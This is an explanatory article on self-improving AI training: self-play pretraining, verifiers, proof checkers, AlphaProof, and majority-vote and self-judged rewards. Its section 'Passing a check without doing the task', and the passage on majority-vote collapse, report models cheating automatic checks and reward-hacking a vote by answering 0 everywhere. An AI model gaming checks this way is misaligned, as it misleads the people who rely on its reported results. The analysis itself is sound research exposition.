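| Small colour images | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 3.93 | 2.27 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |

These are large improvements over random programs, but the models are still poor at predicting text. A loss of 5.34 bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 40 possible bytes. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) reports a loss equivalent to choosing among 5.6 bytes for a slightly smaller network trained from random weights on Wikipedia articles for 10,000 steps. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.98 bits per byte, equivalent to a choice between two, for much larger networks trained almost entirely on web text. The three groups used different text, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 40 and 5.6.

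The DNA result is also less impressive than it looks. The file uses four letters in upper and lower case, and guessing evenly among four letters takes 2 bits per letter. A model could get close to 2.29 bits by learning only which letters occur and the case of the current stretch. Still, the model had to learn the alphabet from the sequence itself.

The main claim in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* is about how the loss falls as computation increases. For each dataset, the researchers took the best result at each level of computation, across different model sizes, training lengths and numbers of averaged copies. They then fitted the curve

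L(C) = E + A C^(−α),

where C is computation, E is the loss that would remain however much computation was available, A sets the initial height of the curve above E, and α sets how fast the loss approaches E. For text, α is 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the remaining gap above E. Published values for models trained on real text range from 0.048 to 0.099.

| Data | α from self-play | α from training on real data |
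|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.066 or 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Melodies | 0.249 | none found |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

A higher α doesn't mean that self-play will overtake training on real text, because the two curves can level off at very different losses. Cowsik and colleagues expect self-play to level off at a higher loss. The fitted values are also somewhat fragile. The two for images differ, even though they come from the same pictures with their bytes in different orders.

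The researchers used losses on real text and DNA to choose the learning rates, the batch size and how closely the generator stayed to random programs. They call this limited leakage, since no real data changed the weights directly. They also gave the machine's language ten shortcuts for operations that human programmers often use, such as clearing a cell.

### What self-play adds

The models trained on random programs had the same language and shortcuts, but their loss fell much more slowly as computation increased. Useful programs are rare among random ones, and none of the 164 million sampled printed a Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The generator had produced all four kinds by round 512, whereas random sampling at the same rate would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find any one of them.

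The generator's programs also became better training data during the run. The researchers built training sets from programs written up to different points in the run and trained a new learner on each. The sets that included later programs contained more learnable structure and led to better predictions of text, audio and images. In Liu, Qi and colleagues' AZR-style experiments, a similar measure had not risen steadily.

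Artificial grammars were a stronger alternative to self-play than random programs were. Each grammar is a small random set of rules for expanding symbols into longer strings, so its output has nested phrases rather like those in language. Models trained on these strings predicted text and code better than the self-play models did, but were substantially worse on images, music and speech. Self-play therefore worked better across different kinds of data, but a hand-designed source could work better if its designer knew that the target was language.

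Self-play also taught the learner to pick up rules from examples. In one test, it saw a series such as 0, 3, 5, 8, 0, 10, 4, 14, 0, 7, 2 and had to give the next number, 9, which is the sum of the last two. After about four examples it got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and after eight it got the upper half right as well. With enough examples, it was almost perfect at reversing strings, looking up items in a list of pairs and keeping track of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Models trained on random programs showed little of this ability. Those trained on grammars were good at looking up pairs but weak on the other tasks.

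### General structure and contingent facts

To explain how a model can improve on data it has never seen, Cowsik and colleagues distinguish two things a model learns from real data. General structure consists of patterns that many processes produce, such as copying, recursion and phrases nested inside other phrases. Contingent information is specific to one world or dataset. A model trained on programs can learn that a name used once is likely to appear again, but running more programs will not teach it the name of the French president.

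They express this by splitting the data term in a standard formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, D_c the effective amount of contingent information and D_u the effective amount of general structure. A, B and C are constants, and the exponents set how quickly each term shrinks. Self-play increases only D_u, so the contingent term stays fixed and raises the floor. If the generator produces new structure at a power-law rate, the loss on real data should fall as a power law too, as it did in the experiments. But the rate is an assumption, and the experiments don't measure D_c and D_u separately. The researchers suggest only cautiously that general structure accounts for much of what ordinary pretraining gains from more data.

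The boundary also depends on what the model can read when it is used. The learner found the DNA alphabet in its input sequence, and with an unlimited context it might in theory learn a whole domain that way, though the facts would still come from real data. In *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, a 2026 Science X article supplied by Tel Aviv University, project supervisor Yoav Levine calls the work a proof of concept with small models. The largest has under 25 million parameters.

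### A head start on real data

Self-play might prepare a model to learn facts faster, even if it can't supply them. Cowsik and colleagues took a 24.4-million-parameter learner from self-play and trained it on real data. It finished training after 320 million bytes of audio, compared with 496 million for the same network starting from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. By the end, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably. They left the computation spent on self-play out of the comparison, reasoning that one trained learner can be the starting point for many later runs.

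That omission matters because the same computation could be used for more training on real data. Stern and colleagues tested this trade-off with several hand-chosen sources, including nested brackets, computer code and cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to their neighbours. With total computation held equal, none of these sources produced a model that predicted text better than one trained on natural text alone, even when there were only 100 million tokens of natural text and the model had to train on them repeatedly.

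Stern and colleagues also re-examined *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), which had found a benefit from synthetic training. They reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity (the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain). But when they changed the scale of some of the network's random starting weights, the model without synthetic training improved by 9.0% and the difference between the two models disappeared.

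Adding synthetic training to training on natural text helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, but the benefit disappeared by a billion tokens. The result of the self-play experiment on real data fits this pattern, since each dataset had at most 255 million bytes. Stern and colleagues didn't test self-play data, which changes as the learner improves and may work better than their fixed sources.

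### Language models that write the generators

Gu and colleagues bring human knowledge back into the search. In PRECOCIAL, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites a Python program that generates synthetic training data. A small network trains on this data and then on real data, and the system keeps the rewrite if the network predicts held-out real data at least as well as the best result so far. Each search tries ten programs and saves computation by continuing to train the same network from one accepted program to the next.

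On Wikipedia text, the resulting programs led to a perplexity of 5.28, compared with 5.47 for a hand-written program and 5.60 without synthetic training. On one of two code datasets, they did no better than no synthetic training. Generators from *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) did worse than no synthetic training on three of the four language and code datasets. PRECOCIAL mainly speeds up learning. Its average lead over no synthetic training across the four datasets fell from 1.69 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps on real data to 0.31 after 20,000. The networks are also tiny, with at most 3.4 million parameters.

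People contribute much more here than in self-play. Claude learned from human text, and its first prompt describes families of rules from the research literature and includes a sample of the real data. The 28 rules in the hand-written program cover skills such as matching brackets, sorting and tracking a changing state. The generated data may not contain English words, but in the final programs these general rules still produce 43–74% of it.

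Claude's knowledge of the task may matter less. Gu and colleagues repeated one search, on a block-stacking puzzle, without showing Claude any puzzle data. None of the 298 rules Claude added concerned planning, yet networks trained on the resulting programs solved 19.6% of the puzzles, compared with 21.6% when Claude could see the task. The system still chose among Claude's programs by training networks on real examples of the puzzle.

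## Checking answers: outside verifiers and the gap between solving and checking

AZR checks its answers by running code, and PRECOCIAL judges its programs by how well they prepare a network for real data. Both loops therefore have a way to distinguish better outputs from worse ones, as the first premise of the argument against closed loops requires. A check is most useful when judging an answer takes less skill than producing it. That is nearly always the case in some subjects, but in others judging takes almost as much skill.

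### When checking is easier than solving

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. Solving a Sudoku may take many false starts, but checking a finished grid only means making sure that every row, column and box contains each digit once. A computer can check each step of a formal proof against the rules of logic in seconds, even if mathematicians spent decades looking for it. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly form a class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that some of them can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

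In these examples, the problem and its answer contain everything the checker needs. A claim that a drug prevents strokes doesn't contain the evidence for it, so someone has to run a trial or find one. Testing a two-year research plan may take two years. A checker can't verify the date of a treaty by calculation, so a model has to consult a document or its own memory.

Memory can still give the judge some advantage. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish the computational advantage in a problem like factorisation from two other advantages. A model may recognise a fact that it can't recall, as a person may pick a name from a list after failing to remember it. A model may also prefer a stronger model's writing to its own without being able to write as well, although nobody can measure that kind of judgement objectively.

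### What a filter gains

Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, and a checker accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. If it instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 48 wrong ones. It has then rejected a fifth of the answers, but the share that are right is still 40%, the same as before checking.

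In general, if p is the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Subtracting the original share p leaves the gain:

gain = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The gain from filtering depends on a − b, the difference between the two acceptance rates. Errors shared by the model that writes the answers and the model that judges them reduce this difference. When one model does both, the errors that led it to a wrong answer also make it likely to accept that answer, so b tends to be high. If b is larger than a, filtering makes the answers worse.

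Hard questions need a much stricter checker. If only 1% of the answers are right, a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the share to only 2.6%, and a model trained on the accepted answers would learn almost entirely from wrong answers. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, every accepted answer is right however rare right answers are, so the system can still learn if it fails thousands of times for each success.

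Repeating the process may not improve accuracy further if the checker consistently accepts the same kinds of wrong answer, because training on accepted answers makes those kinds more common. Suppose the model trains until 64% of its new answers are right. If the checker's mistakes are random, it again accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are right. In the extreme case, where the checker always makes the same decision about the same kind of answer, it accepts everything the retrained model writes. Accuracy then stays at 64%, although the rise in the acceptance rate from 50% to 100% looks like excellent progress.

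### Measuring the gap in language models

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement of language models that judge their own answers. Let f(y | x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to question x, and let u(x, y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model scores its own answers, and a rule turns each score into a weight w(x, y), which might simply be 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Weighting the answers gives a new distribution,

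f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(x, y),

and the generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement in average correctness:

gap = E_x [ E_{y∼f_w} u(x, y) − E_{y∼f} u(x, y) ].

If the checker in the first example had the same acceptance rates on every question, and the model always had a 40% chance of being right, the gap would be 24 percentage points. Because the formula compares answers to the same question, a model can't widen the gap just by accepting more answers to easy questions. A relative version divides the gap by the room for improvement, so 24 points out of a possible 60 is 40%.

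Song and colleagues mostly found no gap in small models. These models could answer some questions, but using their own judgement to choose among their answers didn't help. The relative gap grew with pretraining compute, though only for some ways of asking the model for its judgement. On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero.

The Sudoku result is more surprising. Even on small 4×4 grids, only models with around 70 billion parameters gained from checking their own solutions, although a program of a few lines could check the same grids without a mistake. A particular language model may therefore be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle. When the researchers repeated the cycle of filtering and training, the gains stopped after two or three rounds. Consistent errors in the checker would produce that pattern, but there are other possible causes.

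### Recognising a fact

Davidson and colleagues found a larger advantage for checking facts over stating them than the trivia result suggests. They fine-tuned eight open models, two from each of four families, on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, each worded in ten ways. All the models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. More training usually closed this gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to state the old facts sooner than the ability to recognise them.

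However, recognition was unreliable when an answer changed. After the researchers trained the models on a new answer to a question, the models gave that answer but accepted both it and the old one as correct. Their training data did not indicate that the old answer was now wrong. A loop that relied on this judgement would accept outdated facts.

The researchers also tested commercial models on real records. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones. At those rates, the filter formula implies that 87% of accepted answers would be correct, up from 50% without filtering.

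But the researchers supplied the false scores in this test. A model already rates its own wrong answers as likely, so it may well accept more than 12% of them. Another of their tests supports this suspicion, because the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held a given chart position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A model's own errors are often near misses of this kind. This could explain why Davidson and colleagues found a clear advantage for checking, while Song and colleagues, who had models filter their own answers, found almost none on trivia. The two groups also used different models and facts, however.

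Using a second model as the judge reduces the problem but does not remove it. On historical closing values of the S&P 500 share index, GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same items at over twice the rate expected by chance. If each model failed on 10% of items and their errors were independent, both would fail on 1% of items. At twice that rate, the second model would be right on 80% of the items that the first got wrong, instead of 90%.

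### Checking with a reference solution

A verdict of right or wrong is enough to filter answers, but fixing a wrong answer requires finding the mistake. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, write solutions to hard mathematics problems. A second copy of the model reviewed the solutions and the first revised them, for up to 20 rounds. The reviewer's scores kept rising while accuracy levelled off, much as in the example of the checker that accepts everything.

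The same model could often find the error when it saw a reference solution, because it then had to compare two solutions instead of solving the problem again. Wu and Raghunathan used this difference to train the reviewer to produce, without the reference, the feedback it would have given with the reference.

On the harder of two sets of science questions, which the model had almost never answered correctly, accuracy was 1.5% with no review, 2.1% with an untrained reviewer and 21.0% with the trained one. On the less difficult set of mathematics problems, a trained reviewer half the size of the solver did nearly as well as a full-sized one (26.4% solved against 27.4%). So training can widen the gap between solving and checking, and checking may need a smaller model than solving. But Wu and Raghunathan still relied on reference solutions from outside the model, using them to train the reviewer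 rather than when it judged answers. Without those solutions, the reviewer would have had no better version of itself to imitate.

### What different checks establish

Chen and colleagues rank checks from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's assessment of itself. They observe that loops with stronger checks have shown larger improvements, though they base this on a pattern across the literature rather than a controlled comparison. The table similarly ranks the most common checks in self-improvement loops, starting with the hardest to fool.

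| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows from the axioms and definitions | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended, and whether it matters |
| Program execution | What a program does with a particular input | What it does with other inputs, and whether anyone wanted that program |
| Game result | Who won under the rules | How the winner would do against a different opponent |
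| Unit tests | The program behaves as expected in the tested cases | Untested cases and mistakes in the tests |
| Measured outcome | What happened on this occasion | How much was chance, what caused it, and effects that nobody measured |
| Learned reward model | The answer resembles ones that the original judges preferred | Whether the judges were right, and how to score unfamiliar kinds of answer |
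| The model's own opinion | The model finds the answer plausible | Whether it is true |

Documents and simulators can also be used to check answers, but they are only as reliable as their contents. A model's written verdict, a majority vote among its answers and a measure of its confidence all rely on the model's own judgement.

A verifier's position in the table doesn't measure its usefulness. A patient's recovery is a noisier signal than a program passing its tests, but it is much closer to what the doctor wants to know. Proof checkers and interpreters are dependable partly because they check only narrow properties. Running a program can confirm that it returns 12, but not whether the programmer needed the average or the total.

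### Training against a proof checker

Formal mathematics shows how far a loop can go when its check almost never accepts a wrong answer. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A theorem in Lean is a precise statement in code. AlphaProof tries to prove it using tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. For example, a tactic can split the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. A small trusted program called the kernel then checks the finished proof.

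AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game. Its three-billion-parameter network takes the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how far the goals are from being proved. A search modelled on AlphaZero's then tries the suggestions in Lean. Each tactic loses the system one point, so shorter proofs score better. When a goal splits into several, only the longest branch counts toward the score, which rewards dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

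A chess program can start every game from the same position, but a prover needs a supply of statements to work on. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, producing some 80 million formal statements. A translation that changes a problem's meaning is still useful for training because it gives AlphaProof a precise statement to try to prove or disprove. The system chooses at random which to attempt. The network trains on the proofs and disproofs that Lean confirms before time runs out, so it can learn from false statements as well as true ones.

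This stage took about 80,000 days of computation on Google's TPU chips, spread over many chips at once. By the end, AlphaProof had settled all but a fraction of the statements. For especially hard problems, it can repeat the whole process on a small scale. A language model writes many variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on these before returning to the original. The effect is clear on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry:

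| Computation per problem | Share solved |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% |
| 50 chip-days, with training on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 chip-days, with training on variants | 58.3% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, solved a fourth problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold.

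People supplied much of the material for AlphaProof. The network trained first on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. People also wrote the million original problems. But nobody had to grade AlphaProof's own proofs. This matters because the amount of grading, unlike the initial data, would have grown with every round of training.

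Progress was uneven even with a perfect check. On the Olympiad set, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems after its longest training on variants, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, although Lean checks both kinds of proof equally well. A reliable signal can reward a good proof only after the system has found one, so the condition in the first premise is necessary for improvement but not sufficient. Hubert and colleagues add that research mathematics also requires new concepts and a sense of which questions are interesting, and Lean has no test for either.

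### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's recent mathematical work shows that a model's proofs can be hard to check when they haven't been fully formalized. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten longstanding problems, this time with a complete Lean proof of every result, Quartz (2026) reported.

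On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, including claimed solutions to famous open problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Only some of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the others may contain errors.

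Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. It also reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. Mathematicians had had only a day to check a large collection, so the few corrections are weak evidence of how many mistakes remain.

For the results without formal proofs, readers must rely on human review, which may take months or years for a major claim. Press accounts disagree about how much review has taken place. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as confirmed by OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. The International Business Times account is the safer one to rely on, since the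 Engadget article also says that mathematicians still need to assess the work.

A formal proof would settle whether each theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether the theorem is new or important. It also wouldn't show how the model found the proof. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Engadget, recommends treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

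The same bottleneck would affect a training loop. A model can write proofs far faster than experts can read them, so a loop that learns from unformalised proofs must either wait for experts or use a weaker checker. Translating the proofs into Lean removes the wait, if the translation preserves the meaning of the theorem.

### Passing a check without doing the task

A proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the formal statement mistranslates the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 unless the writer specifies a different kind of number. Someone who forgets this could turn a hard problem about differences into an easy or false one. Mistranslations do little harm in AlphaProof's training, where any precise statement provides practice, but they matter a great deal when a person wants an answer to a particular question.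 For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand.

Unit tests leave more room for this kind of mismatch. Suppose a task asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list and sorts the rest, but none of the test lists contains a duplicate. A program that only sorts will pass every test. Test cases in coding benchmarks can have the same flaw, and they can also reject a correct program because it differs from the reference solution in a detail the task never specified. In the filter formula, missing cases raise b and requirements the task never stated lower a, and both reduce the value of a pass.

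An incorrect program may pass a weak test by accident, but a capable agent can also pass by deliberately exploiting the check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was longer if attempts that passed the automatic check by cheating counted as successes rather than failures. The check alone can't show which figure better describes what the model can do.

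Cheating distorts a score in evaluation, but it does more damage in reinforcement learning, where each false pass also makes the same behaviour more likely. A check can therefore accept a larger share of bad work as training goes on, even if the check stays the same. This means a check with a low error rate on ordinary answers may still become unreliable once a model has trained against it for thousands of steps.

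Engineers can close some of the gaps. SSR restores the original test files before judging a repair, and AlphaProof's environment rejects any step that relies on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, even if the step runs without an error. They can also keep some tests out of training and read a sample of the answers that passed. When a check has weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix, the remaining option is to train against it only briefly, as DeepSeek-AI did when it used preference rewards for R1 only in the last 400 steps.

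## Training on the model's own judgement

A model's judgement of its own answers is the easiest check to fool, but it is available in every subject. The second premise of the argument against closed loops is that this judgement supplies only a limited training signal. Researchers can test the premise by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the true answers and the other with the model's own judgements.

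### Rewards that need no answer key

The simplest internal reward is a majority vote. The model answers a question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give each answer y the reward

r(y) = 1 if y matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

The rest of the training is the same as in RLVR. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), another 2025 system, uses this reward to train a model on a test's questions, without the answers, before the model takes the test. The vote tends to be right when the model's mistakes are scattered. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and the rest are split evenly among six wrong ones, a vote over many attempts will almost always pick the right answer.

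R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models use the same reward but also have the model write the questions. In Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues' *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), the proposer writes questions given only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and the solver answers each question four times. The proposer gets a reward of 1 unless all four answers agree or all four differ. The researchers decided against having the proposer supply the answers too, because both roles share the same weights and there was no reason to trust the proposer over the solver.

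A vote can also reward a consistent mistake. One of the harder questions from a training run was 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and answered 235, but the correct value is about 235.7. If most attempts round down in the same way, 235 becomes the label.

Intuitor, also from 2025, rewards confidence instead of agreement. Its measure, self-certainty, compares the model's probabilities for the next token, p, with an even spread over the whole vocabulary, U:

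self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of KL(U ‖ p),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Self-certainty is zero if the model considers every token equally likely, and high if it nearly rules most of them out. The measure doesn't require short answers that a program can compare, but it tracks correctness only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

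In self-rewarding training, a model judges its own answers in response to a second prompt, and is then trained to favour those it approves. This works to the extent that the model is better at judging answers than at producing them (the generation-verification gap). *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* instead treats a model's abilities as performance in a competitive game against itself, and reports that self-play alone improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at instruction following, mathematics and coding.

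### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. If the attempts are independent and their number N is odd, the right answer wins the vote with probability

Σ C(N, k) · 0.4^k · 0.6^(N−k), summed from k = (N+1)/2 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of N. More votes make the label worse:

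| Number of votes | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 9 | 27% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula for the favourable case, where each attempt is right more than half the time. The chance of a correct label then approaches 1 as the number of votes grows. If the percentages in this example were reversed, a majority vote over 101 attempts would be right 98% of the time.

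Training on a wrong majority label makes the model more likely to repeat the error. Suppose four of ten attempts are right and the other six share the same wrong answer. Rewarding agreement with the majority gives an average reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so R1-Zero's formula scores each wrong answer +0.82 and each right answer −1.22. Right answers become rarer, and the wrong answer wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. By the time all the attempts in this example agree, the average reward has risen from 0.6 to 1 and accuracy has fallen from 40% to zero.

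If each question behaved in this way independently of the others, training could make the model's most common answer to a question more frequent but never replace it with a different one. Accuracy on a single attempt could then rise only as far as the accuracy of the original vote. TTRL exceeded this limit. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that before training, a vote among 64 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After training, the vote was right on 85.2%, and the average single attempt was more accurate than the original vote.

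### How wrong votes cancel out

Wilson and colleagues propose that this happens because the questions don't affect the model independently. Each training step adds up the weight changes calculated from many questions and applies the total to one set of weights. They estimate that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if other wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

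Suppose each of 100 questions contributes one unit of change in the same correct direction, plus one unit of error in a random direction. The correct parts add up to 100 units, but the errors partly cancel and add up to about 10.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated how different rewards would change Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the same set of its answers each time. They compared the direction of each change with the direction produced by true labels. A score of 1 means the directions match, although sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. In some tests they reversed verdicts at random, and in others they reversed a similar share by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right.

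| Reward | Wrong verdicts | Agreement with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Verdicts reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Verdicts reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Intuitor's self-certainty | no right-or-wrong verdict | 0.90 |

The pattern of the errors mattered far more than their number. Self-certainty did worse than voting because it favours the same kind of answer on every question, so its errors are in the same direction. Correcting for length brought its score to 0.97 here, but to only 0.76–0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models.

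In training, true labels still did better. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions for 20 steps, once with voted labels and once with true ones, and tested it on MATH-500. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with voted labels and 26.2 with true ones. The accuracy of a 64-attempt vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with true ones. Voted labels therefore mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more reliably. They also corrected the vote on 13 of 66 difficult test problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others.

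The 40–60 example is accurate for a single question but too pessimistic for a large and varied batch. The premise about shared errors also needs refining. A wrong belief about one problem does little harm, but a habit such as rounding down the result of every division would push the weights the same way each time it appeared, and no batch would be large enough to cancel it.

### Long runs

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for much longer than twenty steps, using votes among 32 answers to each question as labels. They used three sets of mathematics problems and tested the model on competition problems that were in none of them. Peak accuracy was about double the starting model's with each set. With two of the sets, it was about as high as with true labels.

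In the run on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that training with true labels finally reached. Accuracy then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had started writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Training with true labels on the same problems kept improving the model.

In majority-vote training, a model that gives the same answer to every question earns a perfect score, because every vote is unanimous. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps on science questions. Asked about a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, but gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward. Always answering 0 is an error shared by every question, so a large batch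 can't cancel it. The collapse occurs in more than one training set-up. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that voting accuracy dropped sharply in majority-vote training on three Qwen models.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find by testing the model on just 1% of the DAPO problems with true answers. This works well but brings back a small outside check.
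- They took the labels from votes by the original model instead of the changing one. Training became stable, with similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model produced much less of the change that true labels would, even though the labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes.
- They kept only the easiest third of the problems. They could select these without true answers, by how often the attempts agreed. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data, and its accuracy was comparable to training with true labels on the full set.

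The last remedy has an obvious cost for a self-improving system, since it must avoid the questions on which it has most to learn.

R-Zero's early decline fits the same pattern. Liu, Qi and colleagues point to this decline and add that rewards based on self-consistency don't guarantee that the verifier improves as the solver does. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the proposer a few human-written examples and filters for questions of medium difficulty. A small labelled set can also help. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a system started with such a set and produced increasingly accurate labels for other questions over three rounds.

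Performance doesn't always decline after two or three rounds, though. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a self-play system for models that handle images as well as text. Its average accuracy was still rising in the fourth and fifth rounds. The researchers stopped there, so a later decline can't be ruled out.

### Knights and Knaves

Most of these studies let the model vote. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google, instead had the model grade its own reasoning and measured what it lost by not having true labels. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, Ben would be a knight, but then his statement would be true and Ann would be a knight too, a contradiction. So Ann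 is a knight and Ben is a knave. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

The model had the puzzles but no solutions, and training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, judged each solution 16 times.
3. A solution became a good example if enough of the verdicts called it correct, and a bad one if enough called it incorrect. The usual threshold was 60%. The researchers discarded the rest.
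4. Training made the good examples more likely relative to the bad ones.

In a second version, the model criticised and revised its solutions, then trained on pairs in which it had rejected the original but accepted the revision. The comparison runs used true solutions to sort the examples. All the training puzzles in the table had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | True labels |
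|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

More elaborate training helped the 4B model slightly more. Three rounds of training on its own verdicts brought it to 44.1%, and a round on easy puzzles followed by one on puzzles with four or five people brought it to 44.8%. Training on true labels brought it to 53.3%, and Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points.

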